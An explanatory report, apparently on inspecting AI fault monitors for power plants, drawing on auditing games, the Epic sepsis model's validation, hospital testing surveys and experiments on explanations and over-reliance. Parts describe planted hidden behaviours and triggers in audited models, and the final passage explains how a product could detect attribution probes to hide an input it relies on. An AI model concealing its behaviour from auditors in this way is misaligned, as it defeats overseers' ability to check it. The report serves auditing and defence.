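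When the investigators looked only at changes towards "truck", the gradient method was right every time. They did this because they had a hint that trucks made up 28% of the faulty network's training data instead of 10%. As in Anthropic's game, knowing a fact about the training data made access to the internals much more useful.

The method showed which network was faulty but not that a red triangle set off the fault. With that result, a plant's operators would know to distrust their generator monitor, but they wouldn't know that technicians should check the maintenance tag.

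The investigators also had a great advantage because they knew that exactly one of the two networks was bad. A plant normally has one monitor and no fault-free counterpart to compare it with. The nearest equivalent would be the version before an update, if the vendor kept it and it was sound. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models, in which the inspector compares a model with the one its developer started from.

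The study also included language models, where gradients gave no useful patterns and the investigators generally needed hints. One model gave false hope about incurable diseases, but the team noticed its happy endings only after a hint to ask for a story about a person with cancer. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a conference listing of the study, points out that few methods carried over from images to language.

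### Explaining a vision model from its outputs

Black-box methods for images have improved too. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe a way to find out what a classifier associates with a category when the only information available is the probability it gives each picture. For the category "snorkel", the method works like this:

1. Start with a vague description, such as a picture of a random object.
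2. Have an image generator draw it.
3. Show the picture to the classifier and note the probability of "snorkel".
4. Have one language model suggest changes, depending on whether the probability rose or fell, and have another rewrite the description.
5. Repeat up to 1,000 times, keeping the words that raise the probability most.

UNBOX was tested on two classifiers. On the one with an older type of network, the words it found had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true category names, where 1 is a perfect match. Two methods with access to the weights and a set of pictures scored 0.77 and 0.60. On the newer type of network, UNBOX scored 0.49, while the other two methods scored 0.27 and 0.40. UNBOX did less well when the researchers compared the words with real photographs. One of the two methods with access to the weights beat it on both networks, and the other beat it only on the older one.

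UNBOX also found faults that nobody had planted in these two ordinary classifiers. The older network often recognised a snorkel by the water or sea animals around it, and the newer one identified a keyboard's space bar from any scene of someone typing. An operator would want to know about errors like these. However, the evidence is a set of selected examples and does not show how many such errors the method missed.

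A separate test used pictures in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land. UNBOX correctly identified the misleading backgrounds with the words "water" and "branch". Retraining a classifier with this information raised its accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures from 62.6% to 88.6%. UNBOX needed only outputs to find the problem, but correcting it required the training pictures and the ability to retrain.

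The method has limits that matter for embedded products. It works poorly on patterns that are hard to put into words, such as the texture of the leaves behind a howler monkey. It requires probabilities, but a phone filter such as SafetyCore may show its user only a blurred picture. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so 1,000 steps for one category take just over four hours.

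### From planted faults to accidental ones

None of these experiments used a sensor model with a fault its developer had introduced by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools on language models, says it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours also help find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find, because brief extra training changes a small, recognisable part of a network. An accidental fault learned throughout training could be spread more widely.

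In other ways the generator monitor should be easier to inspect. Nobody has trained it to hide anything, and the practice round of the UK game suggests that this makes a large difference. It also has only 310 inputs, each with a name. In a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, the gradient method had to deal with 3,072 unlabelled values, and the changes it produced showed no pattern a person could recognise. If the same method pointed to the monitor's "maintenance tag" input, an engineer would know where to look. This is a reasonable inference from how gradients work, but nobody in these studies tested it.

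The black-box results apply less well to sensor models, which only return a score. The best tools in AuditBench worked by getting a language model to output information it would normally leave out. *Pando* (2026) found that prompting matched or beat every white-box method when a language model's explanations of its decisions were faithful. A generator monitor gives no explanations, so its operator would have to rely on running well-chosen readings through a test copy.

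Most of the investigators also knew that there was a fault to find. A plant's operator doesn't know that, so false alarms matter more. Suppose one monitor in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and an inspection flags 80% of the faulty monitors and 20% of the sound ones. Only about one in six flagged monitors would be faulty. These figures are hypothetical, but the UK team's record with honest models suggests that 20% is not too high a false alarm rate to assume.

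One case in the sources involved an accidental fault in a real model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, for no obvious reason. Anthropic reports that its text-producing tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. People had noticed the symptom before anyone examined the model's internals, and the investigators had access to the weights, the data and the company's staff. The case therefore supports using internals to explain a known failure, such as an alarm that never sounded, more than to search a new product for unknown ones.

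An experiment on sensor models would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could train monitors on recordings from real machines, leaving natural mistakes in the data for half of the monitors, such as a faulty sensor or a tag that always coincides with healthy readings. They would then give the monitors to inspectors with one of four levels of access: a test copy alone, or a test copy with the training data, the weights, or both. To tell a success rate of 50% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence, they would need about 40 faulty monitors at each level, and a similar number of sound ones to count false alarms. Networks of this size train quickly on an ordinary computer, so most of the budget would go to the inspectors' time.

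## Whether paperwork and local testing find faults in products in use

Most operators will never have an inspector with access to the model's weights. They have the vendor's documents and their own records of what the product did, and hospitals provide the best evidence of how well these reveal faults. A large hospital sees thousands of patients a month, learns within days which of them had sepsis, and keeps the model's sepsis scores and the patients' outcomes in the same record system. Hundreds of hospitals run the same model, and the academic ones employ people who publish what they find.

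A power station has few of these advantages. Its generators seldom fail, and if the crew replaces a bearing after an alarm, nobody learns whether the bearing would have failed. The station can copy the hospitals' methods, but it can't expect to have as many cases.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's documents and related studies gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. (On this measure of ranking, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

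In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a vendor's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Without needing the model's formula, they compared the scores it had calculated every 15 minutes for 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 with what happened to the patients. Their definition of sepsis combined the US public health agency's surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage.

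The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested, the 38,455 hospital stays divided like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already treated most of the sepsis patients it caught, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital therefore had to deal with about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped doctors treat sooner.

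The model was right in about 80% of the stays, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right in about 93%. A vendor can therefore make a poor model look good by reporting only the share of correct answers.

The false alerts also wore people down. In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, describes a patient with a lung disease, shortness of breath and a fast heartbeat. The software flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day.

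Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, and that the study had not allowed for this. It also said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Lack of tuning is a more plausible explanation. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then have missed more.

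Epic also cited a study from the University of Colorado's health system, in which the model was more accurate than the warning score in use there. That is compatible with the Michigan result, because a model can perform poorly and still be more accurate than the score it is compared with.

The main cause may have been what Epic trained the model to predict. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that Epic had used hospital billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and the time when a clinician intervened to decide when it began. The model therefore learned to recognise patients whom the hospital would bill for sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A generator monitor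 could have the same flaw. If the vendor trained it on work orders, it would predict when engineers decide to open a machine rather than when a bearing is about to fail.

A 2024 study, also from Michigan, found more problems when it tested how well the model performed before doctors had acted. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives its accuracy as 87% over the whole hospital stay, 62% before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUROCs, in which case the last is barely better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", so its predictions may have reflected what doctors already thought.

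The model's behavior also varied between hospitals and over time. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. A single test at one hospital could not have revealed either problem.

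### What secrecy had to do with it

The model's first independent validation, as the Michigan researchers described it, came about three years after its release, when 170 of Epic's customers were using it. The researchers blamed the growth of proprietary models for an "underbelly" of confidential performance documents without outside review. Each hospital had the vendor's figures but no published results from other hospitals to compare them with.

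Epic disputed that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that its website for users included accuracy measurements and information about training. If so, Epic withheld the formula from the public, but its hospital customers had white-box access to a model simple enough to check with a calculator.

That access does not seem to have exposed the fault. A careful reader might have become suspicious on seeing that the model used antibiotics as an input, since doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. But the coefficients could not have shown that the training labels came from billing codes. The reader would have needed to know how Epic built the model to find that out.

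The case therefore supports both sides of the argument over access. Keeping results confidential probably delayed the discovery of the failure, and information about the training data helped explain it. But the failure was exposed by comparing outputs with outcomes, which any hospital with good records and a statistician could have done in 2019.

Hospitals have tested Epic's second version in the same way, although it is much harder to read than the first. An editorial published with the study was therefore too pessimistic in predicting that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to this kind of local testing.

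### Tests of the second version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It switched to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction, and hospitals could tune the model on their own patients' data. Both changes addressed criticisms that outside researchers had made of the first version.

The second version performed better than the first in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients. This time, Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with the outside results. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

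However, finding a fault does not always get a product replaced. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, even though a better version was available.

The newer studies also show how much a test result depends on choices a summary may not mention. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a trial of the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis the researchers used. When they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75.

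*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system in two ways. The usual way gives each stay one score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. By this method, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave about six false alerts for every true one.

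The researchers argue that this method makes the model look better than it is. It ignores false alerts that a sepsis patient set off days earlier. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave much sooner, after a median of about five hours, so they had less time to set off false alerts.

The researchers then looked at every hour of each stay and checked whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. This measure is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned version and expect tuning to improve its performance. At Mass General Brigham, which had trained the model on its own patients, a similar hour-by-hour measure gave 0.84. The two studies differ in other ways, but the higher result is consistent with Epic's claim that tuning matters.

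Wong and colleagues recommend silencing alerts, and found that muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total. The Tufts researchers disagree, having found that the same rule lowered the AUROC to 0.53 at their hospital. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alerts, and muting then hides the later, correct one. A hospital that wants fewer alerts should therefore test the silencing rule together with the model.

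Power plant operators should ask similar questions about a vendor's claim that its monitor "caught 18 of 20 failures". The monitor's score may have crossed the threshold for five minutes three weeks before a failure, or it may have stayed high for the last ten days before it. Only the second would be much use to the maintenance crew.

### How many hospitals test

Many hospitals depend on their record-system vendor for predictive models, and those that depend on it most tend to do the least testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and nearly four in five of those users had models from their record-system vendor. Among the users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their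 own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing models require the same skills.

The figures rose in the next survey. According to ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and 80% of those had some from their record-system vendor. The share of users that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. But the averages hide large differences:

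| Type of hospital (2024) | Tested all or most models for accuracy | For bias | Monitored them after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the largest record-system vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

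The share of independent hospitals that tested AI for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. About 90% of critical access hospitals that used predictive AI got some of it from their vendor.

The gap may come partly from the question's wording, which covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large system could answer yes because its head office had done the testing. Having a head office that can do this would still be an advantage over an independent hospital.

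The survey can't show how good the tests were. A hospital that ran a six-month trial and one that looked through a spreadsheet would both say they had evaluated the model. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and 15% of users didn't know how many of their models had been tested for accuracy.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the most recent survey, with responses from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. Of these, 69% used predictive AI, and 74% of those users had models from their record-system vendor. Allowing for size and other differences, the fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to build their own predictive models, and 7 points less likely to use the vendor's. The study gives no figures on testing, so it is unclear whether the improvement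 of 2024 continued.

Poorer hospitals therefore most need good paperwork from vendors. HTI-5 is about to end their guaranteed access to source attributes, although there is little sign that hospitals used them much.

### What device makers disclose

Regulators publish summaries of the evidence for the AI medical devices they authorise, but these often omit information a hospital would need. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the summaries for 95.5% of devices did not include the demographic characteristics of the patients in their tests, and those for 91.3% included no assessment of bias.

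Newer products do somewhat better. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised a record 168 AI devices in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the devices' summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases a product catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it doesn't flag. Without both, a hospital can't estimate how many alarms will be false.

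Japan has the same problem. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 approved products and found that none gave the sex, age and ethnicity or nationality of all the patients in tests of the software on its own. Sixteen gave only the number of cases.

One of the Japanese summaries usefully breaks down a lung-scan product's results by make of scanner. The product found 69% of nodules on Siemens scanners and 67% on Philips scanners, but it made an average of 2.9 false marks per patient on Siemens and 1.5 on Philips. A hospital can look up its own scanner and know what to expect. A generator vendor could likewise report results separately for air-cooled and hydrogen-cooled machines without revealing anything about its model.

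These studies count what is in public summaries. Manufacturers may have given the regulator more, or may tell customers more when asked. The studies also don't show that fuller summaries lead hospitals to find more faults.

### When failures are rare

A power plant that wants to test its monitor the way Michigan tested the sepsis model faces two problems of arithmetic. The first affects the alarms. Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and a generator fails in 1% of months:

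share of alarms that are real = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0080 / 0.0575 ≈ 14%

A plant with ten generators would get about seven alarms a year, of which one would be real. If checking a bearing costs £2,000 and a failure costs £500,000, it is well worth making seven checks to prevent one failure. It may not be if each check means shutting down the generator for two days. For half of the alarms to be real, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.2%.

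The other problem is that the plant can't be sure of the 80%. Suppose it has records of 20 failures and the monitor caught 16. The usual exact method finds the range of true sensitivities that fit this result:

- If the true sensitivity were 56%, the monitor would catch 16 or more out of 20 only 2.5% of the time.
- If it were 94%, the monitor would catch 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 56% to 94%. At the top of that range the monitor misses one failure in 17, and at the bottom it misses nearly half. The plant's 20 records are too few to tell an excellent monitor from a poor one.

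The uncertainty has little effect on the share of alarms that are real, which would be about 10% at the low end and 16% at the high end. That share depends mostly on false alarms, which a plant can measure much better because it has plenty of healthy months. With 20 failures in 2,000 machine-months, it would have 1,980 healthy ones, and a 5% false alarm rate over those months has an interval of only about 4% to 6%, if each month counts as a separate test. An operator can therefore learn fairly soon how often a monitor raises false alarms, but may never learn from its own records how often the monitor misses a failure.

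Michigan's hospital recorded 2,552 sepsis cases in less than 11 months, enough to measure the model's sensitivity to within about two percentage points. A plant would need about 246 generator failures to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five points. If its ten generators had 1.2 failures a year between them, that would take 205 years.

Small hospitals have a milder form of the same problem. The Mass General Brigham trial included two critical access hospitals, which together had 11,215 patient encounters but only 31 cases of sepsis by one definition. The AUROC interval for those two hospitals was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the whole system. A critical access hospital that tested the model on its own would learn even less.

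### Pooled results and silent trials

Operators can make up for the shortage of failures by pooling their results. A hundred plants with ten generators each would see about 120 failures a year, and reach 246 in just over two years. They could do this without sharing their readings, as in the 2026 study of four health systems, where each site ran the same analysis on its own patients and sent only the results. A plant could send four numbers: failures caught, failures missed, false alarms, and healthy months without an alarm.

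A pooled figure can be misleading for a site that differs from the others. Suppose the monitor caught 180 of 200 failures in air-cooled generators but only 10 of 20 in hydrogen-cooled ones. The pooled sensitivity would be 86%, far too high for a plant whose generators are all hydrogen-cooled. The plants should report each type separately, although the interval for the hydrogen-cooled generators would still be wide, from 27% to 73%. The sepsis results varied considerably between sites even though all four health systems had tuned the same product.

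The plants also need to test the same model. If the vendor updates the monitor halfway through, or each plant has a differently tuned version, they are combining results for different products. This is another reason to log the version with every score. A contract clause that forbids customers from publishing test results could prevent pooling altogether, so a plant has good reason to have it removed before signing.

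In a silent trial, the product runs on live data and records its scores, but the staff don't see them. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested the second sepsis model this way. A silent trial tests the version that the site will use, with its own sensors and preprocessing, so it can reveal a wrongly connected input within days. It might also reveal the effect of the generator's maintenance tag, because the log would show the score dropping every time a technician set the tag.

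Hiding the scores also stops them from changing the outcome. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the sepsis alerts at their four sites may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. In a power plant, alarms would often make a monitor look less accurate than it is. If an alarm leads the crew to replace a bearing that was about to fail, the alarm looks false in the log because no failure followed. Once the monitor is in use, the plant can reduce this problem by examining every part it removes and recording whether it was damaged.

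A silent trial can test a model only on the failures that happen during the trial. In a year, a plant with ten generators would probably see about six false alarms and one failure. That would put the false alarm rate between about 2% and 11%, but a single failure would show almost nothing about the model's sensitivity.

Running the model silently also carries a risk, because a generator might fail while the warning sits unread in a log. The plant could limit this risk by keeping its existing alarms and letting one engineer outside the control room see any score above 95. Hospitals accept a similar risk while they test a new model, though the four sites in the 2026 study did not. They had come to depend on sepsis alerts and felt unable to switch them off, so they let the new version raise the alerts and ran only the old one silently. When the vendor issues an update, a plant could do the opposite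 and keep the old version's warnings on the panel until the new version has run silently for a few months.

Even a long silent trial can't show what engineers will do when the panel turns red, because they never see the score during the trial.

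## Whether explanations on the screen improve operators' decisions

A monitor's value depends on how the crew responds to its alerts. A shift engineer who sees only a score of 82 has to trust it, ignore it or go and look at the machine. Researchers have proposed several additions to the screen to help with this choice. In most experiments with such additions, people agree with the AI more often, which helps when it is right but can do harm when it is wrong.

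### A fuller display

The table shows the generator monitor's panel before and after these changes. All the entries are invented.

| Part of the display | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Generator 2: red | Generator 2: red. Possible bearing wear |
| Confidence | 82 out of 100 | 82 out of 100, likely range 65 to 93 |
| Main inputs | Nothing | Change over nine days: bearing vibration +30 points, bearing temperature +28 |
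| Training range | Nothing | Warning: the load is lower than in almost all the training data |
| Source evidence | Nothing | A button that opens the past year's readings from each sensor |
| Recent errors | Nothing | Last ten alarms: three faults confirmed, seven with no fault found |
| Advice | Inspect within 30 days | Check the vibration with a hand-held meter today; inspect within 30 days |

The range around the score shows how uncertain the estimate is, and the record of recent alarms shows how often such estimates were right. Staff need both, because a score of 82 does not mean an 82% chance of failure, and a model can give a narrow range around a wrong estimate.

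The training-range warning is the hardest item to get right. If the vendor trained the monitor on healthy machines, a failing bearing would produce readings outside the range of the training data, so a warning triggered by any out-of-range reading would appear with nearly every genuine alarm. The warning would be more useful if the vendor applied it only to operating conditions, such as load and cooling, and not to symptoms of a fault.

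The panel should show this warning even when the score is green. An explanation that appears only with an alarm can't help when there is no alarm, as happened during the 78 days when nobody noticed the rotor's short circuit.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a similar display for a nuclear control room. It always shows the state of the plant, the most likely diagnosis and whether the conditions for starting the matching abnormal operating procedure are met. A colour-coded panel shows how long the operators have before the plant shuts down automatically. They can click to see other possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level, and the readings behind them. A sensor warning appears only when a sensor is faulty. Cho and Lee based the design on an analysis of how operators think during abnormal events,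 but they have not yet tested it with operators.

Network engineers have comparable needs. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey of tools that predict mobile network performance, found that developers often add explanations as an afterthought, such as a general ranking of inputs. Such a ranking can't show why a particular mast is performing badly, just as knowing that vibration is usually the most important input wouldn't help generator 2's crew. The survey recommends giving each prediction with an uncertainty estimate, the likely local causes, and the effect of changing settings the engineer controls.

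### When the advice is wrong

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. In their experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. They worked on two cases alone, then on six with AI advice. In three of the six, the advice came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

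Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The difference between those last two figures could easily be due to chance.

One biased model relied on signs of age, such as bone density, so its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs. Even with this clue, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but the clinician has to work out how the model used them and whether that makes medical sense.

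Seeing the whole model may not help either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some participants could see how the formula worked.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom in a New York apartment, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the price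 more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

This is the best evidence here for a training-range warning, although the researchers chose the unusual apartments themselves, and a real warning would sometimes be wrong. The participants were also not property experts, and an experienced engineer might notice strange readings without a warning.

In the experiment where seeing the formula did no harm, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having staff make their own judgement first and showing the model's workings only when someone asks.

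### Drone alerts and a persuasive chatbot

A first judgement doesn't protect people if they abandon it too easily. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the system's verdicts. Another had a dashboard with charts, attributions and a tool for trying different inputs. A third could question a chatbot that put the same kinds of evidence into words. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after they used the tool.

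| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who always agreed with the system would have been right 70% of the time. The explanations therefore raised people's accuracy to roughly the system's own, and made people agree with it more. An employer could get much the same result by telling staff to obey the system. With the generator monitor, where only about three alarms in ten are real, staff who obeyed every alarm would make about seven unnecessary inspections out of ten.

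Users rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard and trusted the two about equally, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had 19 people and there were only six wrong verdicts, but the drop in the last row is large.

Other experiments with written explanations had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and hardly changed their overall accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after reading its explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65%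 to 62%, a change too small to mean much.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit. Explanations made people more likely to follow good advice or reject bad advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. They did not measurably discourage people from overriding the AI when it was wrong.

### Radiologists, surgeons and spacecraft

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists each received 20 cases, with a scan and a short description of the patient. Some worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

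Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The benefit remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer statistically significant among cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this restriction also removed cases in which the AI's help could have mattered most.

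Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, much like those who saw a diagnosis alone. Those who saw a ranked list followed them more often. When the first choice was wrong, they still chose it 63% of the time if the explanation was otherwise correct, and 80% of the time if the explanation was wrong too. These figures are rough, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, but they are still a reason for caution about control-room displays that list several possible diagnoses, such as Cho and Lee's.

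A visual explanation may help operators less than written reasoning. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the AI raised this to 88.5%, but the increase was not significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

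Detailed explanations may help most when the AI is unsure. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI assistant called Daphne. In one session, Daphne used words to describe how likely each diagnosis was, and in the other it gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the numbers and justifications were particularly effective in those cases. Because the two always appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

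There is little evidence from industrial control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It compared four levels of support, the highest of which included AI. That design can test whether AI support helps, but not whether explanations add to that help. CISA and ASD's ACSC called it an open question whether explanation tools are adequate for operational technology, and none of these experiments answers it.

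### Links to the original record

A product can show staff the evidence for a model's answer, instead of explaining how the model reached it, and let them judge the answer for themselves. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, studied a tool that does this for AI summaries of patient records. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the software opens the original note and highlights the matching sentence.

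The researchers watched 46 medical students and doctors use the tool on two invented patient records, in sessions of about 30 minutes. The participants gave it an average usability score of 86.25 out of 100. Several liked being able to check an important statement without searching through a whole note.

The study did not measure whether anyone caught an error, or how quickly. All three researchers own shares in Abstractive Health, which developed the tool. The result shows that clinicians found the tool easy to use, but the drone experiment showed that people can like a tool that makes them less critical.

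The links can also treat a sentence that contradicts the summary as support for it. The software picks the sentence in the note that is most similar to the one in the summary, and classes the match as verified if the similarity is at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. "The patient has a history of seizures" might match "the patient has no history of seizures" quite well. A doctor who trusted the match without clicking to read it would miss the contradiction.

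Links also can't reveal what a summary has left out. If an AI office assistant's summary omits a job applicant's professional qualification, the manager has no sentence to click on.

### Checking the vendor's explanation

An explanation that comes with a product is the output of another calculation, which can also be wrong or misleading. Even two correct attributions can disagree. Suppose the generator monitor's score follows this formula for readings near the current ones:

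score = 12 + 5 × (vibration − 3) + 2 × (degrees above normal)

Today the vibration is 9 millimetres per second and the bearing is 20 degrees above normal, so the score is 12 + 30 + 40 = 82. Compared with a typical healthy machine, which has a vibration of 3 and a normal temperature, temperature added 40 points and vibration 30, so temperature contributed more. Nine days ago the vibration was also 3, but the bearing was already 6 degrees above normal and the score was 24. Compared with that day, vibration added 30 points and temperature 28, so vibration contributed more. A crew that sees only "main cause: temperature" can't tell which comparison the vendor chose.

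A vendor could also design a product so that its explanations hide an input the model relies on. Many attribution methods change some inputs and record how the output responds, which creates combinations of readings that no real generator would produce. A program could detect these combinations and use a harmless formula for them, while still running real readings through the original model. The attribution could then give the maintenance tag no weight even if the original model relied on it. Honest mistakes, like the one that reversed LIME's explanations, are probably more common.

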